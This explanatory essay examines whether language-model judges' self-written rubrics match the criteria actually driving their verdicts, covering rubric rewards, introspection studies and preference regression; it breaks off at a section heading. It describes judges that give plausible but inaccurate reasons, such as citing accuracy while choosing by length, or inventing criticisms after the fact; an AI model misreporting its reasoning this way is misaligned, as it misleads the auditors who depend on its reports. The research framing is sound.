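# Can a language model state the criteria it judges by? Self-written rubrics and internal preferences

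## How language models judge answers and write criteria

A large language model is a program that produces text, trained first on a very large body of writing and then adjusted to follow instructions. Developers can use such a model to grade answers as well as write them. They give it a question and one or more candidate answers, ask which is better or how good each one is, and record the reply. A model in this role is called a judge, and its choice or score is called a verdict. Many developers also want to know what criteria the judge uses, so they ask it for a short explanation or for a rubric, which is a written list of the qualities that count for or against an answer. The basic set-up does not guarantee that the criteria a judge writes down are the ones that produce its verdicts.

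### The judge and its verdict

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the standard formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it reads one answer and gives it a number. The pairwise prompt calls for impartiality, lists factors to consider, such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, and requires a short explanation followed by the verdict as a letter in double square brackets, which a few lines of code can extract. If a correct solution exists, the prompt can include it for comparison.

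Comparing answers in pairs can take far more judgments than scoring them singly, since sixteen answers need sixteen scores but make 120 possible pairs. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that training with a pairwise judge takes roughly six times as long as training with a judge that scores answers singly. However, single scores can miss small differences between two answers, and they tend to shift when developers change the judge model. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes pairwise judging as central to collecting preferences, while single scores are used when someone needs an absolute grade, as in marking student work. Pairs have a clear advantage for studying what a judge values, because a researcher can make two answers differ in a single known respect and see which one the judge prefers.

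Laboratories use these verdicts for two purposes, one of which is evaluation. Human graders are slow and expensive, while a model judge can compare a new version of a chatbot with the old one on thousands of open-ended questions overnight.

The other purpose is training, where the verdicts have more lasting effects. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes several answers to a prompt, each answer receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure makes highly rewarded answers more likely. For chatbots, the rewards originally came from a second model, the reward model, which learned to predict the choices human annotators made between pairs of answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes two ways a judge can replace the annotators. The judge can label the pairs from which the reward model learns, or it can supply the reward directly.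 Either way, training moves the model toward whatever the judge favors, so a judge that favors long answers is likely to produce a wordy chatbot, even if nobody intended that.

### Rubrics

Some tasks hardly need a judge, because a program can compare the answer to an arithmetic problem with the known solution or run code against a set of tests. Training on such automatic checks worked well for mathematics and programming, and developers wanted something similar for medical advice, essays and research reports, which no program can check. They usually used reward models instead, but these tend to favour superficial features such as length and formatting. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a middle way between automatic checks and reward models, in which a judge assesses each answer using a list of small checks written for that particular question.

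The word "rubric" comes from education, where it means a marking scheme. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a rubric for language models should have criteria that are explicit, organized, separable from one another, and open to independent checking. A failed item on a checklist gives a developer a clue about what went wrong, which a bare score of 6 out of 10 does not. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) attributes the spread of rubrics partly to this readability and partly to control, since a developer who wants safer or more concise answers can, at least in principle, edit the list.

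The rubric below, lightly shortened, comes from the data that Gunjal and colleagues released. The question is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and why. It also covers emulsifiers and the role of K<sub>sp</sub>, a constant that describes how readily a salt dissolves. The weights are those the team attached to each label when it computed rewards.

| Criterion | Label | Weight |
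|---|---|---|
| States that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains this by contrasting polar ethanol with non-polar benzene | Essential | 1.0 |
| Discusses the role of K<sub>sp</sub> | Important | 0.7 |
| Explains, with an example, how emulsifiers could change solubility | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the chemical properties of the acid and the solvents | Important | 0.7 |
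| Avoids applying constants for ionic compounds to a covalent acid | Pitfall | 0.9 |
| Adds further examples or detail | Optional | 0.3 |

To turn the list into a reward, the judge answers each item yes (1) or no (0), and a formula combines the results:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w<sub>k</sub>c<sub>k</sub>) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w<sub>k</sub>)

Here c is the yes-or-no judgment on a criterion and w is its weight. The weights above add up to 5.3. An answer that names the right solvent, explains the polarity and avoids the pitfall, but meets no other criterion, earns 2.9 of 5.3 points, a reward of about 0.55. If it also discusses K<sub>sp</sub> properly, the reward rises to about 0.68.

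Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation. They also use an implicit version, in which the judge receives the answer and the whole rubric, labels included, and returns a single rating from 1 to 10. A reader can learn much more about the scoring from the rubric when aggregation is explicit. The score is then calculated outside the model using the rubric's stated weights, and the only obscure part is how the judge decides each yes or no. With implicit aggregation, the judge weighs the criteria itself. The labels may well influence it, but no calculation forces an "Essential" item to count for more than an "Optional" one.

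For HealthBench, a medical benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 rubric criteria for 5,000 conversations, according to Chen and colleagues. They name cost as the main limitation of writing rubrics this way and the reason so many groups have turned to automatic construction. By 2026, rubrics written wholly or partly by models had become common. Developers of large models also use written criteria. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* mentions Kimi K2, a general-purpose Chinese model trained in part with explicit success criteria, and Baichuan M2, a medical model whose training includes a rubric generator.

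The prompt that asks a model for a rubric is usually short. In *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026), the model receives a description of the task and writes a handful of criteria, each with a name, a description, a scale and a brief scoring instruction. A separate prompt then asks a model to apply the criteria to answers. The more detailed prompt in *MatrixReward* (2026) shows the model a question with four answers already ranked by quality and asks for three to five criteria, each weighted from 1 to 3, that would also suit other valid answers to the question. It also tells the model to avoid "rewarding verbosity by itself." *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests judges that write the rubric from the user's instruction alone, before seeing the answers.

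A rubric is self-written when the same model writes it and gives the verdicts. The rubric can come before the verdict and guide it, as in the procedures just described. A researcher can also collect unaided verdicts, given with no rubric in the prompt, and ask the model in a separate conversation what it judges by. That rubric plays no part in the verdicts, so it can match them only if the model's description of good answers happens to agree with the way it chooses, or if the model has some knowledge of its own grading.

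### What happens inside the judge

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates the lists, mixing in information from other tokens. The numbers a layer produces are called its activations. They change with every prompt, and researchers with access to the model can record them and search them for information, for example with small classifiers called probes. The model's parameters are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. Training sets these numbers, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next.

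Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes its parameters and therefore its behavior. For example, Vicuna-13B, one of the chatbots in the study by Zheng and colleagues, is a version of LLaMA-13B fine-tuned on conversations. LLaMA-13B itself was trained only to continue text. Developers fine-tune judges in the same way, on examples of good judging. The preferences a judge learns this way are spread across its parameters and aren't listed in any code.

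After the last layer, the model has a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next one. A judge can therefore give its verdict in a single token. If the prompt ends by asking for A or B, the verdict depends on which letter is more probable at that position. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) uses similar prompts. One tells the judge to consider helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, and then asks for a whole number from 0 to 100 "with no explanation." The number alone does not show how much accuracy, for example, affected it.

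A written explanation is further output, often a hundred tokens or more, and it can affect the verdict only if it comes first. A model that gives its verdict first then continues from the letter it has written, and it could do so fluently for either letter. If the explanation comes first, as in the prompts of Zheng and colleagues, the judge has its own reasoning in context when it chooses, so the reasoning can affect the choice. It may not, though, because the activations may have favored one answer before the explanation began, and the explanation may simply have followed that preference. Both kinds of judge are in regular use. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judges, includes one that only names its preferred answer and another that first writes its own reference answer and analyzes both candidates. Models that reason at length before replying, now common, are an extended version of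 the judge that explains first.

### The long answer and the short answer

Suppose a user asks why pasta takes longer to cook in the mountains. A short answer correctly explains in two sentences that the air is thinner there, so water boils at a lower temperature and the pasta cooks more slowly. A long answer, with five paragraphs and headings, explains air pressure and boiling points correctly but then wrongly advises turning up the flame under the boiling pot to make the water hotter. In an open pot, more heat only makes the water boil away faster.

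Suppose a language model is judging two answers and prefers the longer one. When asked why, it writes that it chose that answer for its accuracy. When asked in a new conversation for the rubric it uses for such questions, it gives accuracy the largest weight and adds that length alone should earn no credit.

The case is invented, but Zheng and colleagues documented a similar one. They padded an answer about molecular biology by restating two list items, without adding information. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, preferred the padded version and called it "more detailed and accurate." The researchers' standard prompt for comparing answers includes the instruction "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation."

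Several things could have happened in the pasta case. The judge may have chosen the long answer for its length and tidy headings, and cited accuracy only because it is a respectable reason to give. Or it may have missed the mistake about the flame and preferred the long answer because it seemed correct and contained more correct statements. The judge would then have described its criterion accurately but misjudged the answer. Or its activations may have registered the mistake, but other features outweighed it. The letter and the explanation would be the same in all three cases, so rereading them cannot show which one occurred.

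Three kinds of evidence might show how a language model judges answers. The first is the criteria it states. The second is its choices, which a researcher can use, over many pairs of answers, to estimate how much length and accuracy each affect the verdict. The third is its activations, which may contain a trace of an error that the judge did not mention in writing. These kinds of evidence bear on different questions and need not agree. A judge could state that accuracy matters most, choose mostly by length, and still carry the information in its activations that the advice about the flame is wrong.

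The difference matters to anyone who audits a judge by reading its rubric, such as an engineer deciding whether a judge is fit to supply rewards, or a hospital that wants to know how a system grades medical advice. Neither can read every verdict or work out the judge's preferences from billions of parameters, but both can read a one-page rubric. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, argue for rubrics partly because written criteria are open to inspection and "auditable," while in ordinary judging the criteria stay hidden in the model. But reading the rubric helps only if it governs the verdicts, or at least describes them correctly, and there are reasons to doubt both. Zhang and colleagues warn that judges without explicit constraints tend to invent criticisms after the fact to justify a biased choice, and Siro and colleagues suggest that rubrics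 written by people may not match the way a model represents quality internally.

An auditor who trusts the rubric in the pasta case will approve a judge that may be rewarding padding. If it is, a chatbot trained on its verdicts will learn to pad. Editing the rubric may not help if the verdicts never depended on it. But dismissing the rubric can also be a mistake. If the judge was choosing by accuracy but got the physics of boiling water wrong, correcting for length would not fix the fault. That judge needs a reference answer in its prompt or better knowledge of physics.

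## What makes a statement of criteria faithful

The judge in the pasta case wrote that it chose the long answer for its accuracy. That statement could sound sensible but be false, be true only by coincidence, or be true but leave out whatever mattered most. In the strict sense, a report is faithful if it matches how the judge chooses and also comes from the process it describes, but many papers use "faithful" to mean only that the report matches.

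### Five properties of a report

A report is plausible if a reader finds the stated criteria a sensible reason for the verdict. "Accuracy" is an easily plausible criterion because people expect a grader to reward correct physics. But anyone can assess plausibility without examining the judge, so it is no evidence of how the judge chooses. Training that rewards explanations people like could make the reports more plausible without changing anything else.

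A report is accurate if it matches how the judge chooses across many pairs of answers. (The pasta judge used "accuracy" to mean getting the facts right, which is more clearly called "correctness".) A researcher could check the report by planting a factual error in one of two otherwise identical answers and counting how often the judge prefers the correct one. She could then pad one answer without changing its facts. If the judge consistently prefers the correct answer and padding doesn't affect its choices, the report is accurate. The judge must be able to recognize the errors, though, and it may not have been able to recognize the mistake about the flame.

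In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) calls a model's description of its internal state grounded if it causally depends on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model may correctly call itself "a transformer-based language model" just because it was trained to, without inspecting its own architecture. Similarly, the pasta judge may choose by correctness but cite it only because nearly every marking scheme in its training data does. A researcher could test this by fine-tuning the judge to prefer brief answers and asking for its criteria again. If it still cites correctness, its first report was probably accurate by luck.

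A report is complete if it names every criterion that has a substantial effect on the verdicts. If a judge gives some weight to correctness but more to length, the report "I look for correctness" is true but incomplete. Completeness is a matter of degree. Nobody wants a list of a thousand tiny influences, so a researcher has to decide how large an effect must be before leaving it out counts as a fault.

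Finally, a model has privileged access if it knows something about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence would lack. To test the pasta judge, a researcher could show a second model the same questions, answers and verdicts and ask it to write a rubric. If that rubric predicts the judge's later choices as well as the judge's own rubric does, the test gives no evidence of privileged access, though the judge's rubric may still be accurate and useful.

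### Where the properties come apart

Suppose a judge gives most weight to correctness and, when asked for a rubric, writes one from common sense that does the same. The rubric is accurate, so an auditor can rely on it, but it is not grounded in the judge's own criteria, and the auditor could have written it herself. If a fault in training made another judge reward padding, that judge would probably write the same rubric, which would then be inaccurate. Rubrics written from common sense are therefore wrong about the unusual judges that an audit is meant to catch.

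Stored self-knowledge fails in a different way, because it may stay the same when the model's preferences change. Suppose a company fine-tunes a judge to prefer brief answers, and the training text happens to include a sentence saying that this judge prefers brief answers. The judge can now describe its preference correctly by repeating the sentence. It may even describe it better than an outside observer who has never seen the training text, so a fair comparison must give both the same evidence. If the company later fine-tunes the judge on verdicts that favor thorough answers, its choices change, but it may still repeat the old sentence. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, give the example of a model with the cached knowledge "I am risk-seeking." They point out that training cannot supply such knowledge for every situation, so it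 may fail in unfamiliar ones, where a safety team would most like to rely on it.

A report can also name true criteria and omit the decisive one. Suppose a judge lists correctness and clarity as its criteria. Both affect its choices, and the report may even be grounded, but length determines most of the verdicts. Each listed criterion would pass a test on its own. The list as a whole is inaccurate only if it implies that nothing else matters. A plain list doesn't imply this, but a rubric that divides 100 points between correctness and clarity falsely implies that length doesn't count. Asking for weights therefore makes an omission easier to detect. The pasta judge's rubric explicitly stated that length earned no credit, so a researcher could test that directly.

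### Nisbett and Wilson's observers

Psychologists were comparing people's self-reports with outsiders' guesses long before language models could write rubrics. The best-known example is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one of its studies, 52 passersby examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone denied that it had affected them when interviewers asked about it directly.

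The stocking experiment shows that people can be wrong about why they chose something, but not where their explanations come from. To investigate that, Nisbett and Wilson turned to observers. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counselor. The researchers varied five details: whether the file said that the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the subject expected to meet her afterward. The subjects rated how likable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant seemed, then said how each detail had influenced each rating. Because different subjects had read different versions, the researchers could work out the true effect of each detail from the average ratings.

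A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, read a one-line description of each detail and said how it would influence their opinion of someone. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Rating | Subjects' reports compared with observers' guesses | Subjects' reports compared with true effects |
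|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

On intelligence, the observers' guesses had a correlation of 0.98 with the true effects, so they did at least as well as the people who had made the judgment. On the other three ratings, they did about as badly as those people. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying the same everyday theories about what influences a judgment. They compared this to a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may simply have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that his worst enemies had not been present.

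The observers' reports show that someone who never made the judgment could produce the same report, so the correlation of 0.94 is no evidence of inner access. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a report should count as a sign of awareness only if it is more accurate than one from observers with a general description of the situation. The same standard applies to a judge. A self-written rubric that predicts 90% of its verdicts is no evidence of inner access if another model, working from common sense, writes one that also predicts 90%.

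Both groups did badly on three of the four ratings, and their mistakes matched, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.89. Poor accuracy alone would not show that the groups drew on the same source, but if the subjects had had even limited insight into their own judgments, some of their errors should have differed from those of strangers. The word-association study in the same paper found a similar pattern. Students who had memorized the pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent, but they explained that it was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. Their reports about which word pairs had influenced them agreed to some extent with observers' guesses, but both were slightly negatively correlated with the real influences.

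The intelligence rating has the opposite weakness, because both groups did almost perfectly. The subjects could have had real access to their reasons while the observers reached the same answers from general knowledge. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objected that treating this similarity as proof of no access confounds the test. Each correlation also rests on only five details, and other psychologists found evidence of access when they reanalyzed the experiment. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that their studies do not show people could never be accurate, and that some subjects may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. A tie between subjects and observers therefore doesn't prove that access is absent, though a report that is more accurate than a well-informed observer's is good evidence of privileged access.

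### The dispute over definitions

Researchers disagree about whether a language model must describe itself more accurately than an outside observer could before its self-report counts as introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a less demanding "lightweight" definition, under which a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report.

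Comșa and Shanahan apply this test to two cases. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a short poem about elephants and described its creative process, which supposedly included reading the poem aloud several times. The model cannot read aloud, and they conclude that it was imitating the way human writers talk about their work. In the second, they asked an older Gemini model about its temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. At a low temperature, the model correctly estimated from its consistent, unadventurous recent responses that the setting was low. They count this as a minimal example of introspection because the temperature affected the text and the text affected the estimate, although at a high temperature the model did not get the answer right.

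Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) reply with an example in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the reading when he wakes. If the man then says he has a fever, his report is accurate and his body temperature caused it, but he has not introspected, because anyone else could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues propose that introspection must give more reliable information about an internal state than any equally easy method available to a third party.

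They also reran the temperature test on four OpenAI and Google models, asking each for a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second study, models were no better at judging their own temperature than other models were. Accuracy was no better than chance in any condition, which shows that the models could not determine the setting by any means. The lightweight definition would therefore have excluded most of these reports too, so the result supports the stricter definition less than it seems to.

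Whether a judge's report counts as introspection can depend on the definition. Suppose a judge reads its last hundred verdicts, notices that the longer answer usually won, and reports a preference for length. Comșa and Shanahan could accept this as introspection. Lindsey would not, because his criteria include internality, meaning that the influence of the state on the report must not pass through text the model has already produced. The report also fails the standard of Song and colleagues, because any other model could have read the same verdicts. An auditor may not care whether it counts as introspection, since it is accurate and will change if the judge's behavior changes. But she could have got the same report from a different model, so she has no particular reason to ask the judge.

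### Models that predict themselves

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, designed an experiment around the outside observer. They asked models hypothetical questions about their own behavior, such as what the second character of their reply would be if they were asked to continue the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would continue with "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers ran the original prompt separately to see what it did.

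Models were poor at predicting their own behavior without training, so the team fine-tuned each one on up to 30,000 examples of what it did. They then trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behavior, and tested both on new kinds of prompts. Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. More data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

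The team also changed the behavior of the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself by fine-tuning it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training contained no hypothetical questions. Afterward, the model's predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. If the model had relied on a fixed set of memorized facts about itself, its predictions would not have shifted in this way.

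Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may be simulating themselves. To predict the second character of its reply, a model would work out the reply internally and then read off that character. That would explain why the models failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. This possibility also limits what the result can show about rubrics, because a judge could predict its own verdict on the pasta answers by silently judging them and still have no information about whether length or correctness decided the verdict.

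One of their negative results is closer to what an auditor wants to know, because it concerns how a particular influence affects a model's choices. They tested whether a model could predict if it would change its answer when a user replied, "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, well above the 50% baseline, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. As with the intelligence ratings in 1977, the self-reports were good, but an outsider did at least as well.

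Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that even the positive results have another possible explanation. Models differ in their training data and in how they generalize, so a model may predict itself best just because it resembles itself more than any other model does. A fair comparison would use an observer nearly identical to the model. If the model predicts itself better than that observer does, privileged access becomes a more convincing explanation.

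They tested 21 open models from four families, some of which differed only in the random numbers that started their training. The tasks needed no fine-tuning. In one, the researchers took pairs of sentences, S₁ and S₂, that differed in a small point of grammar, and measured each model's preference directly from the probabilities it gave them:

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

They also asked the model which sentence was better English and computed a second score, ΔMeta, from the probabilities of its two possible answers. If a model has privileged access, its ΔMeta should follow its own ΔDirect more closely than it follows a twin's ΔDirect.

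The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, and it was no higher than the correlation with a twin's probabilities. A second experiment, in which models chose between two possible next words, gave the same result. Song and colleagues use "faithfully reflect" to mean only that prompted answers match internal knowledge, so they are testing accuracy alone. The models had plenty of knowledge about grammar, and most answered the questions well, but their answers contained nothing specific to themselves. The team acknowledges that larger closed models might do better, and the models it tested had no training in self-prediction, so the result narrows Binder and colleagues' claim without refuting it.

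### Causal bypassing

Observer comparisons test for privileged access, but testing for grounding requires changing something inside the model and seeing whether its report changes too. Morris and Plunkett describe a flaw they call causal bypassing, which affects most experiments of this type.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a judge's report of its criteria depends on its actual preferences. She changes the preferences, perhaps by fine-tuning the judge on verdicts that favor brief answers, and confirms that it now chooses brief answers. When she asks for its criteria, it replies "brevity". This doesn't show that the report depends on the preference, because the training may have changed the preference and separately made the judge more likely to write the word "brevity". In that case the report would be accurate and the experiment would give the same result, even though the report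 didn't depend on the preference.

In fine-tuning experiments, the second route is through the training examples. A model trained on thousands of verdicts in favor of brief answers could separately learn from them to choose brief answers and to describe itself as preferring them. Morris and Plunkett note that Betley and colleagues, who trained models to take risks and then asked about their attitude to risk, had raised this possibility about their own results. Studies that train numerical preferences into a model and ask it to report them face the same difficulty.

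Other researchers intervene through the prompt, for instance by adding a hint that changes the model's answer, and check whether the model mentions the hint. The bypass is easy to see here, because a model could mention the hint just because it is in the text, even if it didn't affect the answer. Changing the activations directly can also give misleading results. If a researcher adds activity associated with the ocean and the model says it is thinking about the ocean, the added activity may just have made the word "ocean" more likely.

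Only an intervention with no plausible second route would avoid the problem. Morris and Plunkett knew of one experiment that seemed to qualify, Lindsey's concept injection, which first appeared in 2025.

### Concept injection and its critics

Lindsey begins by finding a pattern of activations that represents a concept. He gives the model a prompt such as "Tell me about dust", records its activations, and subtracts the average activations for other words. The result is a vector, a list of numbers that represents dust. He then tells the model that he may inject "thoughts" into it and asks whether it detects one. On some trials, he adds the vector to the model's activations as it reads the question and replies. A trial counts as a success only if the model coherently reports detecting something before it has written the concept's name, and then names the right concept.

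Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. On 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The same vectors did not make it say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so they had not simply made the model more agreeable. Morris and Plunkett focused on the word "yes". A vector for dust has nothing to do with receiving an injection, so they saw no way for it to produce a true report of an injection except through the disturbance it caused. Naming the concept was much weaker evidence, because a dust vector could easily make a model say "dust".

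A reader named Derek questioned this in a comment on their post. Suppose a playwright has bet that he can work the word "aardvark" naturally into a play. He writes a scene in which a scientist stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether the patient notices anything. The patient says yes, because that lets the playwright make the next line about an aardvark. An injected vector might similarly push the model toward mentioning dust at some point, and claiming to detect a thought is the easiest way to bring dust into the conversation. The model's "yes" would then be accurate even though it hadn't recognized the injection. Morris and Plunkett wrote in a note added to their post that the experiment might not avoid this problem after all.

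Lindsey tested the objection by changing the last line of the prompt to tell the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected no injected thought. The model could then talk about dust just as easily after saying no. Claude Opus 4.1 still reported injections on 18% of 50 trials. Derek accepted this as decent evidence for Lindsey's interpretation but thought a subtler bypass remained possible. That seems right, because the new prompt removes only one reason to say yes, and nobody knows all the effects of an injected vector.

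The replies in 2026 reach different conclusions. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection when there was none. At the best layer, Qwen detected injections in 53.9% of coherent trials and Llama in 31.7%, but neither named the right concept in more than 14% at any layer. About three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". The models seem to detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is, and Lederman and Mahowald liken this to the people in the 1977 studies, who filled in their explanations afterward. A model that can detect an injection may still be unable to state accurately in a rubric how much weight it gives correctness relative to length.

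Their controls also showed that some of the yeses were false. At many layers, injected models were just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection. Even at one of the better settings, in 29% of trials Qwen said it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the better layers, models still detected real injections more often than they gave these absurd answers, so a tendency to say yes doesn't fully explain the detections.

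*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, another 2026 study, found no successes by Lindsey's full standard, including in a sweep of layers 70, 90 and 100. Lederman and Mahowald had found that detection in the same model was strongest at layer 30 and fell to 4.3% at layer 70, so the two results may conflict less than their titles suggest.

*Introspection or entropy?* offers a simpler explanation for the open models, which is that an injection makes the output more random. If a model normally gives "no" a very high probability, anything that evens out the probabilities will produce more yeses. The team behind a competing study replied in the comments on the paper that they switch the injection off before the model answers, and that the model can still identify the concept. But when Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, correct identifications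 fell sharply. They also argue that a concept can remain more probable after an injection without the model recognizing it.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces detection in open models to a two-stage circuit. Features in the layers just after the injection respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later features that would otherwise produce the default answer "no". Models that have had only their initial training on text lack this circuit. The study also reports that a simple push toward agreement cannot explain the detections, which makes the crudest kind of bypass unlikely, at least in the models it examined.

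Even so, the circuit may be detecting oddity in general. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which they tampered with the prompt instead of the activations. Three open models could not reliably tell the two kinds of tampering apart. Singh and colleagues argue that introspection requires both privileged access and a second process that monitors the first. They point out that a model relies on its own activations when it labels a film review as positive, and nobody calls that introspection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) rejects the contrast between introspection and detecting anomalies. It adopts Lindsey's criteria, under which noticing an internal change is introspection if the report is grounded and internal and does more than translate the change directly into words.

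## The criteria that a model's choices reveal

Checking whether a judge's report is accurate requires a separate estimate of how the judge chooses. A researcher can get one from the judge's unaided verdicts on many pairs of answers. She records how the answers in each pair differ, then uses logistic regression to estimate how strongly each difference affects the verdict. These estimates are the judge's fitted weights, which she can compare with its reported weights, the ones it states when asked.

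### From verdicts to weights

Logistic regression gives the probability that the judge prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A) = s(b + w·d)

Here d is a list of differences between the two answers, one for each attribute. In the simplest coding, a difference is +1 if A has more of the attribute, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they have the same amount. The list w contains a weight for each attribute, and w·d is the sum of the differences after each is multiplied by its weight. The number b represents any tendency to choose the answer labeled A, whatever it contains. The logistic function, s(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), converts the total into a probability. A total of 0 gives 0.5, and larger totals give probabilities closer to 1.

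In the pasta example, let A be the short, correct answer and B the long one with the mistake about the flame. A is ahead on correctness (+1) and behind on length (−1). Suppose b is 0 and the judge's fitted weights are 1 for correctness and 2 for length. The total is 1 − 2 = −1, and s(−1) is 0.27, so the judge should choose the correct answer in about 27 of 100 pairs like this one. Now suppose the judge's rubric gives correctness a weight of 2 and length 0. The total is then 2, and a judge that followed the rubric should choose the correct answer in about 88 of 100.

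Some pairs of answers would expose this difference much better than others. The table gives the probability that the judge chooses A under each set of weights.

| How A differs from B | Fitted weights (1 and 2) | Stated weights (2 and 0) |
|---|---|---|
| More correct, same length | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Longer, equally correct | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| More correct and longer | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| More correct but shorter | 0.27 | 0.88 |

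If the correct answers in a test set were always the longer ones, the judge would choose them 95% of the time, and a researcher could easily conclude that the rubric was accurate. To test the rubric, she needs pairs in which the answers differ only in correctness or only in length, or in which the correct answer is the shorter one.

In practice, the software works backward from the verdicts to find the weights that make them most probable. It can't separate the overall size of the weights from the consistency of the judge, so *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) interprets only the ratios between weights. If the fitted weights in the pasta example were 2 and 4 instead of 1 and 2, the judge would have the same priorities but follow them more consistently, and it would choose the correct answer only 12% of the time. A rubric that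 gives correctness 80 points out of 100 contains no information about consistency, so it is fairer to compare ratios. In the example, length counts twice as much as correctness in the judge's choices but not at all in its rubric, and rescaling the weights can't remove that difference.

### Choices depend on beliefs too

The researcher assigned the value of +1 for correctness in the pasta example, but the judge may have missed the mistake about the flame. If it often misses such mistakes, a regression on the researcher's labels will give correctness a low weight, even if the judge always chooses the answer it takes to be correct. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that correctness has little effect on the judge's choices. She can reduce this problem by asking the judge, in a separate prompt, which answer is more correct, and using its reply instead of her own label as the difference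 in correctness.

Yamin and colleagues faced the same problem with medical decisions. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked them to diagnose an illness, rule it out, or defer the decision. A model may diagnose heart disease because it assigns the disease a high probability, or because it assigns a fairly low probability but treats a missed case as much worse than a false alarm. If the two errors are equally bad, and deferring is not an option, diagnosing the disease makes sense only when its probability is above 50%. If a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 20%. Researchers can therefore infer little about a model's priorities from a diagnosis unless they also know what probability the model assigned to the disease.

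Yamin and colleagues therefore asked for the probability separately, then estimated the penalties for a missed case, a false alarm and a deferral that best explained each model's decisions. They tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout on heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. They also asked each model to state its own penalty ratios, first for the task in general and then for particular patients. All of the models struggled to describe the penalties that explained their decisions and to adopt different ones when a prompt specified them. No model's decisions fitted a fixed set of penalties perfectly, so some of the mismatch between stated and estimated penalties may have arisen because the models had no exact ratio to report.

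### Twenty-one judges and 87 attributes

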